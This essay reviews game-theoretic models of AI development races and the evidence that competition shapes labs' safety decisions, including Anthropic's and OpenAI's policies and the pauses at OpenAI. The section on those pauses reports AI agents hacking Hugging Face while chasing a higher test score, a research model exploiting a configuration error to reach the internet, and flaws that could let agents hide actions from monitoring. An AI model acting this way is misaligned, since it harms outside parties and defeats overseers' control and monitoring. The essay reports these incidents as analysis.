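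In *AI arms race*, one commenter objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that "a super death ray of doom" would fit equally well. A reply admits that the model fits many problems but suggests it suits AI better than most, because AI offers everyone huge benefits if it works and could do equally drastic harm if it fails.

If enmity falls to zero, the risk disappears both when the teams know nothing and when they know everything, so in these two cases all of the risk is due to rivalry. With zero enmity there isn't really a race, since nobody gains by finishing first.

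When each team knows only its own capability, x, the safety level it chooses, s(x), approaches x as enmity approaches zero, so a team with a capability of 0.3 still chooses a safety level of only 0.3. For two teams, the remaining probability of disaster is 67% if µ is 0.5, 33% if µ is 1 and 8% if µ is 2. It falls as µ grows but never reaches zero.

In this model, the weakest possible team almost never wins, so it loses almost nothing by dropping its precautions, and even slight enmity is enough to make it do so. A slightly stronger team then has to cut its own safety, or it might let an even more careless team win. Each stronger team responds in the same way, up to the teams that are strong enough to be completely safe.

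The formula doesn't hold when enmity is exactly zero. It would give every team with a capability below 1 a score of zero, but Armstrong and colleagues derived it by assuming that a more capable team has a higher score. Complete safety for everyone is also an equilibrium at zero enmity, because a team that doesn't care who wins can't do better than certain success.

The remaining 33% risk depends on the rule that even the slightest lead guarantees a win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, a weak team sometimes wins by luck, so it has something to lose from a disaster. Their formula gives complete safety as enmity approaches zero. The 33% is therefore not a measure of the danger AI would pose in a world without races.

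### Which results depend on which assumptions

The model depends on the assumption that safety precautions slow a team down. If they didn't, every team would choose complete safety and the most capable team would win. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubts that safety and speed conflict so much. Customers may reward a careful company, and if AI has to work closely with people, making it safer may also make it more useful.

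A reader replied that cases where companies already have good reasons to be safe shouldn't affect what people work on, since the other cases need more attention. That may be right, but anyone estimating how dangerous a race is has to count both kinds of case. Competing developers will probably still do safety work that makes their products sell better, so the model applies best to precautions that delay them and benefit them little, such as an extra month of testing.

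Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team chooses its safety level once, at the same time as its rivals. Another commenter on *AI arms race* objects that a laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe their current work could end the world. This objection is a good reason to doubt that teams are safer when they don't know their own capability, since a laboratory that doesn't know it is close to dangerous AI has less reason to slow down. It counts less against the claim that knowing a rival is close behind makes a team careless.

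Because each team chooses only once, it also can't reward a rival for holding back or punish it for rushing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time and finds conditions under which both can pause.

The assumption of equal enmity matters less for the general results than for deciding whose enmity to reduce. When everyone knows every capability, the leader chooses a safety level of ∆/e because of what the runner-up would do, so e is the runner-up's enmity. Suppose one of two teams is 0.2 ahead. If the leader has an enmity of only 0.1 but its rival has an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2. If the leader has an enmity of 1 and its rival 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety. A well-meaning laboratory that leads a close race may therefore be very careless, and lowering its own enmity further would not make it safer.

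The model also leaves out enmity above 1, meaning teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. Leaders who believed "Better dead than Red" would have been in this group. *To regulate or not* (2019) allows for a disaster that hurts only the careless team, but this model does not. If a disaster hurt only the careless team, each team would have more reason to be careful and less reason to worry about a careless rival.

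In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, even if the losers were more reckless. The finding that extra teams can reduce the danger depends heavily on this assumption. In the example with µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the winner of a race between five teams has a 1.3% probability of causing a disaster. A team picked at random from the five would have a 30% probability if it finished its AI, compared with 15% in a race between two teams. If the losers also finished their AIs, five teams would therefore be far more dangerous than two.

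Finally, in the model, a team that chooses s = 1 can never cause a disaster, so a lone developer faces no risk and rivalry can account for all of the risk. Suppose instead that even the most careful developer had a 10% chance of disaster, so that the AI worked with probability 0.9s. The value of winning and the value of a rival's success would fall in the same proportion, so the teams would choose the same safety levels. Two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 that knew nothing would still choose 0.5. The probability of disaster would be 55%, compared with 10% if neither team cut corners, so the race would add 45 percentage points.

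But if AI is so hard to control that even the most careful developer would fail 90% of the time, the same teams would have a 95% probability of disaster, and the race would add only 5 percentage points. They would cut just as many corners, but even full precautions would have prevented disaster only 10% of the time.

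## What later race models change

In the racing-to-the-precipice model, teams choose their safety level once, a disaster hurts all of them equally, and no team can respond to what its rivals do. Later models drop these assumptions one at a time. In some, a more dangerous technology makes rivals more careful, while in one, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

### When only the careless team suffers

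*To regulate or not* models a race that lasts many rounds, in which each team either follows safety procedures or ignores them. A safe team pays for its precautions and works at speed 1. An unsafe team works at a higher speed, s, but has probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The model's 100 teams race in pairs and tend to copy whichever approach has earned more.

Suppose the final prize is so large and so close that earnings along the way hardly matter. Count it as worth 1 to a team that wins it alone at normal speed. Two safe teams tie and get 1/2 each. Two unsafe teams also tie, but they finish s times sooner, which makes the prize worth (1 − p)s/2 to each. Both teams are therefore better off being safe if

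p > 1 − 1/s.

When an unsafe team races a safe one, it can expect (1 − p)s and the safe team gets nothing. Safety spreads more easily than recklessness only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals:

1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)(s/2 + s), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, unsafe behavior dies out without any regulation. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all the teams were safe, but teams copy the winners and all become unsafe. Below 33%, everyone does better when all the teams are unsafe, and regulation could do harm, according to the paper. The middle range is larger when more than two teams race, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

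This is a reasonable model of companies whose failures mainly hurt themselves, but not of extinction. At a 30% risk, two unsafe teams can expect to earn 5% more than two safe ones (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05), so recklessness is the better outcome in the model. That gain would not justify the risk if a setback killed everyone. The model also assumes that teams watch others fail and copy the survivors, which would be impossible after extinction.

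The paper does include a version in which a setback also hurts the other teams, and the results for short races stay the same. This is probably because a safe team that loses to an unsafe one gets almost nothing anyway, so the setback can't make it much worse off. The model treats losing the race as about as bad as a disaster, as an enmity of 1 does, although most people would much rather lose a race than die.

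### Prisoner's dilemmas and coordination problems

A shared disaster changes the game in a way that is easiest to see with the two laboratories that choose whether to test fully or hurry. Suppose that if either of them hurries, both lose d, the expected cost of a disaster. Laboratory A's payoffs are then:

| | B tests fully | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3 | 0 − d |
| **A hurries** | 4 − d | 1 − d |

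If B hurries, A loses d whatever A does, so A hurries too, however large d is. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 − d by hurrying, so A tests as long as d is more than 1. B's payoffs work the same way.

When d is less than 1, each laboratory hurries whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When d is more than 1, each laboratory wants to do what the other does. This is a coordination problem with two equilibria, one in which both test and one in which both hurry.

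The two problems need different solutions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory gains by breaking a promise to test, so someone has to punish cheating. In a coordination problem, neither laboratory wants to cheat if it is confident that the other is testing, so reliable information about each other's testing may be enough.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds the same switch. In their model, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the expected loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first, which is 1 in the table above.

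*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes some evidence that AI companies face a coordination problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks are weak evidence, because an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to pause and would have no reason to admit that he planned to cheat.

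The laboratories may also disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose A thinks d is 5 and B thinks it is 0.5. B hurries whatever A does, and A knows this, so it hurries too. One laboratory that thinks the danger is small can therefore start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid.

### When rivals can change their speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists as *Racing to Ruin*, models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research and institutions improve at a constant rate, which raises the level of capability that people can handle safely. Disaster cannot strike while both firms stay at or below this safety threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster could strike at any moment and end both firms' profits forever.

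The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and that the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability. Profits then grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and about 5% if both pace. The firms prefer racing together if the hazard rate above the threshold is less than 5% a year, because racing adds 5 percentage points to their annual growth. At a hazard rate of 4%, no equilibrium keeps them pacing forever.

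If the hazard rate is above 5%, both firms would rather pace together, but each may still race if it expects the other to. Suppose a firm is level with the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that will never slow down. By pacing, it can keep both firms safe until the rival catches up. But pacing halves the growth its own progress brings, from 20% to 10%, so pacing is worthwhile only if the hazard rate is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are therefore both equilibria. Above 10%, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not, because a leader would slow down even if its rival wouldn't.

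In general, if α is the growth a firm gets from its own racing, β is the growth it loses to its rival's, and g is the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of full speed, the limits are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The model also limits how long the firms will wait if they are already above the threshold. They can pause until safety research catches up, but their existing systems remain dangerous in the meantime. If they discount future profits by 15% a year, the formulas give these results for two firms that are level with each other:

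| Hazard rate above the threshold | Equilibria | Longest pause they will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | racing | none |
| 7% a year | racing or pacing | about 1.7 years |
| 12% a year | pacing | about 3.9 years |

If safety research needed five years to catch up, the firms would race forever in all three cases. A high hazard rate therefore leads to pacing only if the firms have not already gone too far ahead of safety research, and nobody knows where that threshold is for real AI.

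A lower hazard rate can make disaster more likely in this model. At a hazard rate of 12%, two firms that start at the threshold can pace forever with no risk of disaster. At 4%, they would race instead, with a 55% chance of disaster within 20 years and near certainty eventually. Faster safety research can make disaster less likely because pacing then slows the firms less. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two limits would fall to 2% and 4%, and pacing would become possible at a hazard rate of 4%.

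When the hazard rate is low, rivalry is only part of the problem. At 4%, both firms earn more by racing forever than by pacing forever, so an agreement between them would not make them pace. They race because they consider only the profits they themselves would lose in a disaster. According to the paper, firms would pace more readily if they also considered what everyone else would lose.

### How far two rivals go

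In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from developing more capable technology rather than from using existing technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh compare the danger to a disaster that is triggered when someone reaches an unknown level of technology.

A firm has to compare the growth in profits from going further with the hazard rate. Suppose two firms are level, and going further would raise either firm's profits by 30% a year, but the hazard rate has reached 35% a year. If one stops and the other sees it, the other could pull ahead, but the gain wouldn't be worth the danger, so it stops too. The first firm knows this, so it can stop without expecting to be overtaken. When each firm sees immediately what the other does, neither goes past the point where the hazard rate exceeds the growth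 in profits.

They also go at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never left the starting line. How much further they go depends on the market. Two of the paper's examples allow a rough comparison of the probability of disaster:

| How the firms make money | Rival never starts | Both firms race |
|---|---|---|
| They compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology | 44% | 78% |
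| They sell the same product, and better technology lowers their costs | 23% | 25% |

In the first market, being ahead lets a firm take its rival's share, so rivalry adds 34 percentage points to the risk. If the prize were always split evenly, rivalry would add nothing. In the second market, rivalry adds only about 3 points, because a firm with no active rival also wants lower costs. These percentages depend on arbitrary values for profits and danger, but they show that two races can look equally intense and add very different amounts of risk.

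Fudenberg and Koh report that Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) add market structure to a race in which firms choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) as a model in which rivals can learn more about a risky technology by waiting. This gives them a reason to wait that doesn't depend on their rival's response. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of the race, luck helps decide the winner, and the incentive to cut corners in a close race is weaker.

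### Seeing a rival stop

If a firm takes a long time to notice that its rival has stopped, the rival loses more by stopping, because it falls behind while the other firm keeps advancing and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh find that when detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are still other equilibria in which both stop.

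This happens only if detection is very slow. In one example, the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, and the firms discount future profits by 10% a year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. It is hard to imagine a large AI company hiding a pause from its competitors for that long.

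In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a continued race is easier to hide because firms may have more capable AI internally than they have released. Two firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once it sees the other break the agreement. But a firm that cheats can build up a lead before releasing anything, so the agreement holds only if the lag before release is short enough. With the invented numbers from the pacing example, the agreement can survive a lag of up to about a year at a hazard rate of 5.5%, and about 4.7 years at 7%. An independent organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could shorten the lag by monitoring development inside the companies.

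This makes information look helpful, although in the 2016 version of the racing-to-the-precipice model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. The models differ in what teams learn and whether they can respond to it. In the 2016 model, each team learns its rivals' capability just before everyone makes their only choice, so a leader can't slow down and see whether a close rival follows. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm learns what its rival has done while it can still respond, so each firm has a reason to slow down first.

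Inspectors might therefore do more good by confirming that a laboratory has paused than by publishing how close every laboratory is to the leader. But these tasks are hard to separate, because a new model that is much more capable than expected may be the best evidence that a laboratory never paused.

### Doubting that a rival would stop

Even with good information, a firm may fear that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh model this by giving each firm some probability of being a "crazy type" that always races. With the same numbers as before and an average detection time of two years, their formulas give three possibilities:

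- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster with certainty.
- Between about 9% and 17%, there is one equilibrium in which willing firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
- Above about 17%, two willing firms are increasingly unlikely to race forever. At 50%, the chance that they do is at most about 4%.

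The first boundary seems easy to meet when the hazard rate is 1 a year, but it rises steeply if the technology is less dangerous. At a rate of 0.6, each firm must think there is at least a 38% chance that the other is willing to stop. A firm that stops first gives up its position for a chance at safety, and safety is worth less when the danger is smaller.

Faster detection doesn't always help either. If each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, they can both stop at once when detection takes three years. When it takes one year, neither stops, because each would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If detection takes less than about seven months, stopping becomes possible again because a willing rival would follow so quickly.

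Disaster is certain in the worst cases only because the modeled race never ends. If the race ended after two years, and the risk with it, the chance of disaster would be 86% at a hazard rate of 1 a year and less than 10% at a rate of 0.05 a year. "Racing to ruin" is therefore best read as a result about firms that never choose to stop, since something else might end the race before disaster occurs.

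### When a larger catastrophe deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It models the moment when a country decides whether to deploy AGI before its rival does. The AI works with probability π and is then worth V to whoever deployed it, while the other country gets nothing. If it fails, both countries lose D. Deployment also costs I. The payoffs are

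- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. A country does better by deploying first whenever V is more than I/π, however large D is.

With invented values of π = 50%, D = 100 and I = 10, the country deploys if V is more than 20, but it expects a net gain only if V is more than 120. If V is 60, its expected payoff is −30 if it deploys and −50 if it lets the rival deploy. The paper calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper limit to 1,020 but leaves the lower limit at 20, so a worse catastrophe doesn't deter countries from deploying and widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss.

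This result differs from that of the models in which danger leads firms to slow down, and the difference comes from assuming that the rival is certain to deploy if the country waits. In the table of the two laboratories, that assumption leaves only the column in which B hurries, where d also cancels out.

Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q if the country waits. If it doesn't, nobody deploys and both payoffs are zero. The country then deploys first only if

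V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D) / π.

| Probability that the rival deploys anyway | Lowest V if D = 100 | Lowest V if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 30 | 120 |
| 50% | 70 | 520 |
| 0% | 120 | 1,020 |

The size of the catastrophe matters in every row except the first. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back, a larger catastrophe can discourage deployment. A country could ignore the danger of extinction only if it were almost certain that its rival would deploy.

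*Strategic Preemption* defends its assumption by saying that the race has already begun, so a rival's progress is the default rather than a choice that a country can prevent. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model, by contrast, the countries decide whether to cooperate before the race starts. The assumption could be right for the last days of a race between two governments that can't see or trust each other, but it is less convincing for years of development in which each side can observe the other and change course.

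The danger can even encourage deployment if a country thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose it thinks its AI has a 60% chance of working and its rival's has a 50% chance. With D = 100 and I = 10, it would deploy first if the AI had any value to it. Deploying first cuts the probability of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10, enough to cover the cost of deployment. Two countries could each believe their own AI is safer, though at least one would be wrong.

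The models also differ on the effect of a smaller AI disaster that people survive. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that it would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster that convinced two firms that the hazard rate was 7% instead of 4% would make pacing possible. But the firms might not draw that lesson, since each could decide that only its careless rival was at fault.

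### Which results survive

A more dangerous technology has no fixed effect on a race. The effect depends largely on what a developer achieves by holding back:

| Model | What holding back achieves | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| *To regulate or not*, short race | protects the careful team from its own setbacks | fewer teams cut corners |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | removes the danger if the rival paces too | pacing becomes easier |
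| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | ends the danger once both firms stop | firms stop sooner |
| *Strategic Preemption* | nothing, because the rival deploys anyway | deployment is no less likely |

*Racing to Ruin* also describes a variation in which technology stays dangerous after all firms have stopped advancing it. A higher but constant hazard rate then prolongs the race, because stopping no longer brings safety and firms have less future profit to protect. They stop only when going further would increase the danger quickly enough.

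Later models only partly support the advice to reduce enmity. In the invented example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the lower limit would rise from 5% to 10% if a rival's progress did not harm a firm. At a hazard rate of 7%, the firms would then race where they could have paced before, because racing together is more profitable when neither firm's progress hurts the other. Reducing what a developer gains from its own lead is more reliable. It lowers both limits in that model, makes teams safer in the racing-to-the-precipice model, and raises the value at which countries deploy in *Strategic Preemption*. A windfall clause could do this by taking money from the winner, whether or not it also helped the loser.

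These models also share, in some form, the result that rivals can end up taking risks both would have preferred to avoid, though not at every level of danger. When the danger seems small compared with the profits, developers may race because they want to, and ending the rivalry would not make them stop. How dangerous developers believe AI to be can therefore matter as much as how closely they compete.

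## Evidence that competition changes safety decisions

All of these models assume that developers take less care because they have rivals. Nobody can run the same AI company both with and without rivals and compare its precautions, so the evidence comes from volunteers playing a game and from what AI companies have written, said and done.

### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han describe an online game for two players, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Players also earned points in each round:

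| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split the points if they tied.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback.

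Players often chose unsafe development in all three groups, and the rules help explain why. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, that player would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that one choice would carry only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player could expect about 99 points.

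Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected fewer unsafe choices in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and they expected unsafe choices from people who were generally willing to take risks, which they measured with a separate task. Neither prediction held. The 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development about equally often, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10% group, expecting a bigger contrast, but it did not differ significantly from the others in their regressions.

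They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players, leaving out the first round. The clearest was that when the players were level and a player had just chosen safe development, the odds of that player making an unsafe choice next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The link with falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But when a player had just made an unsafe choice and the rival a safe one, the same estimates imply that the player was slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again if they were ahead rather than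 behind.

The researchers also built an evolutionary model with four types of player. One is always safe, one is always unsafe, and the other two copy the rival's last move but differ in their first move. The model reproduces the broad differences between the three groups, but the researchers chose these types after seeing how people played, so the match adds little independent evidence.

### What the experiment leaves open

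The experiment's main limitation is that every player had a rival. It can show how people behave at different points in a race, but not whether they would have been more careful without a rival. Testing this would require some volunteers to play alone for the same prize, with the same chance of a setback.

It also can't show that one player's unsafe choice caused the other's. Both players' moves depend on everything that happened earlier in their game, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect. Even if players did copy their rivals, they might have done so not from fear of losing but because they took the rival's move as a hint that unsafe development was advantageous, which it was in any single round. Someone with no rival might learn the same thing from watching a stranger play.

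The players also risked only their own earnings from a short online game, so people might behave quite differently if a disaster could kill everyone.

The researchers cite earlier experiments on contests that support the premise more directly. Participants often took greater risks when doing so improved their position relative to others, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the prize. But the effect varied with the rules and whether people had won or lost before. The participants were also volunteers playing for a prize, so the results may not apply to a company with lawyers, investors and a safety team.

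### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies' own policies are more direct evidence of how they make safety decisions. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

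Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

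An appendix now makes some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
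| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when a competitor is close and has weak safeguards, which is also when the race models predict that developers will take the least care. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the policy still had an appendix of commitments about competitors.

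Anthropic has said in writing that, without rivals, it would delay if it had to. This is unusually good evidence of what a company would do without competition, but it is a promise about the future. Anthropic acknowledges that no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, so it changed the policy in anticipation of that choice.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the change. It wrote that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had done little about AI safety, and that one company might be unable to provide the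 strictest safeguards alone. RAND describes its highest security standard for AI models as "currently not possible".

Without rivals, Anthropic would still have had ambiguous tests and a security standard it couldn't meet. It could have kept its promise by waiting, but it would have lost revenue. In January, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* had cited reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $9 billion and that it was about to raise over $10 billion. Revenue is therefore a plausible explanation, but it is hard to separate from rivalry. A monopolist that paused for a year would probably keep most of its customers, while Anthropic's could go to OpenAI or Google. Rivalry with China may also have contributed, since Anthropic blames the lack of regulation partly on a political shift towards competitiveness.

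Competition can also spread precautions. Anthropic says its original policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. This is modest evidence of what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", because a company willing to copy a rival's safety document or an easy safeguard may still refuse the much greater burden of stopping training for six months.

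### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months before Anthropic changed its policy, OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under these rules, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

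There is a reasonable argument for this clause. If terrorists can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded system, strict safeguards on OpenAI's system do less to stop them. But if several companies reason this way, each could lower its standards a little after someone else's careless release, and each step could look harmless compared with the existing risk. By promising to remain more protective, OpenAI rules out leading such a decline, but it could still follow partway.

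The clause drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. It would have no purpose if OpenAI had no rivals, so it is clear evidence that the company thought rivals' behaviour might affect its own requirements. It only permits OpenAI to relax them, so it is not evidence that the company has done so.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions claims that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Pressure from rivals could explain this, but so could better tools. OpenAI says it built automated tests because it was improving its models more often, and an automated test can be faster and more thorough than a manual one. But competition may be one reason the improvements came so often.

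Poor testing can also have causes unrelated to competition. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company with no rivals would have the same problem, though it would have more time to work on it.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said in Davos

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that he would probably support a joint pause. He also discussed a slower pace with Amodei in another session there. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could adapt, but that it would require coordination. He was sure that the best researchers could solve the technical safety problem if they had time and worked together, but he said it would be much harder if they were split among projects racing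 each other.

Amodei said that he wished he had Hassabis's longer timeline of five to ten years. When the moderator pointed out that he could slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

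Taken literally, this means that only the race between states prevents a slowdown, which is hard to accept. A ban on selling chips to China would not slow OpenAI, Meta or xAI, whose leaders were not in the conversation. A month later, Anthropic justified its new policy by referring to other AI developers in general, not only to foreign ones. Amodei was also arguing for a chip ban, so he had a reason to stress China.

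Both men may sincerely want to slow down, but saying so required little of them. Their remarks are therefore better evidence of what executives believe, or want others to believe, than of what they would do.

### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI gave up some training time after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI explained in August that it needed the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

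OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next major model, because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this might be the first time a leading AI company has committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after blocking internet access and setting teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

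These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the premise, in which no company can stop unless the others do. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work in the middle of a race. But the pauses were short and partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued in August. OpenAI said that the new safeguards had come at "great cost", but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company that was reportedly trying in January to raise more than $50 billion.

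The pauses also came after the incidents. A developer without rivals might have spent longer checking that its systems were secure beforehand, but people make configuration errors in unhurried organisations too. In July, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI may not have realised what they would do to get one. If so, the cause was ignorance or poor management, and removing OpenAI's rivals would have helped only if the company had used the extra time to find the problem.

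Later events partly support this explanation. OpenAI faced much the same competition in August as in June, but it had learned something about its own agents. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the hack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His perception of the danger seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour, though embarrassment and the prospect of lawsuits or regulation probably helped too. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

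Rivalry could still explain why the pauses ended when they did. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this by 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. A developer with no competitors could have waited for them to check. But it might have resumed just as quickly, because idle computers are expensive even without competition.

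Anthropic initially responded to the August pause by saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It didn't mention falling behind. The company's explanation may be true, or the company may have believed it because it was convenient while a competitor was paused.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

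In July 2026, employees of several rival AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and political tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They were especially worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

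Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, found the letter striking because the industry has so many bitter rivalries. But the signatories did not all want the same thing. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while Peter Wildeford said many signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause.

The letter is consistent with AI companies facing a coordination problem, but also with a prisoner's dilemma, since employees who expected any voluntary agreement to fail would want the government to restrain everyone. Signing required little in either case, and most signers don't decide when their company trains or releases a model. A better test would be whether companies slow down once they can reliably check that their competitors have done the same.

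### How much the evidence can support

The best-supported claim is narrow: competition makes developers less willing to promise long and costly delays. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said this in writing, in different ways. There is much less evidence that competition has already made a particular system more dangerous. Establishing that would require knowing which precautions a company considered, why it rejected them and whether they would have worked. Internal schedules and emails might contain this information, but public statements rarely do.

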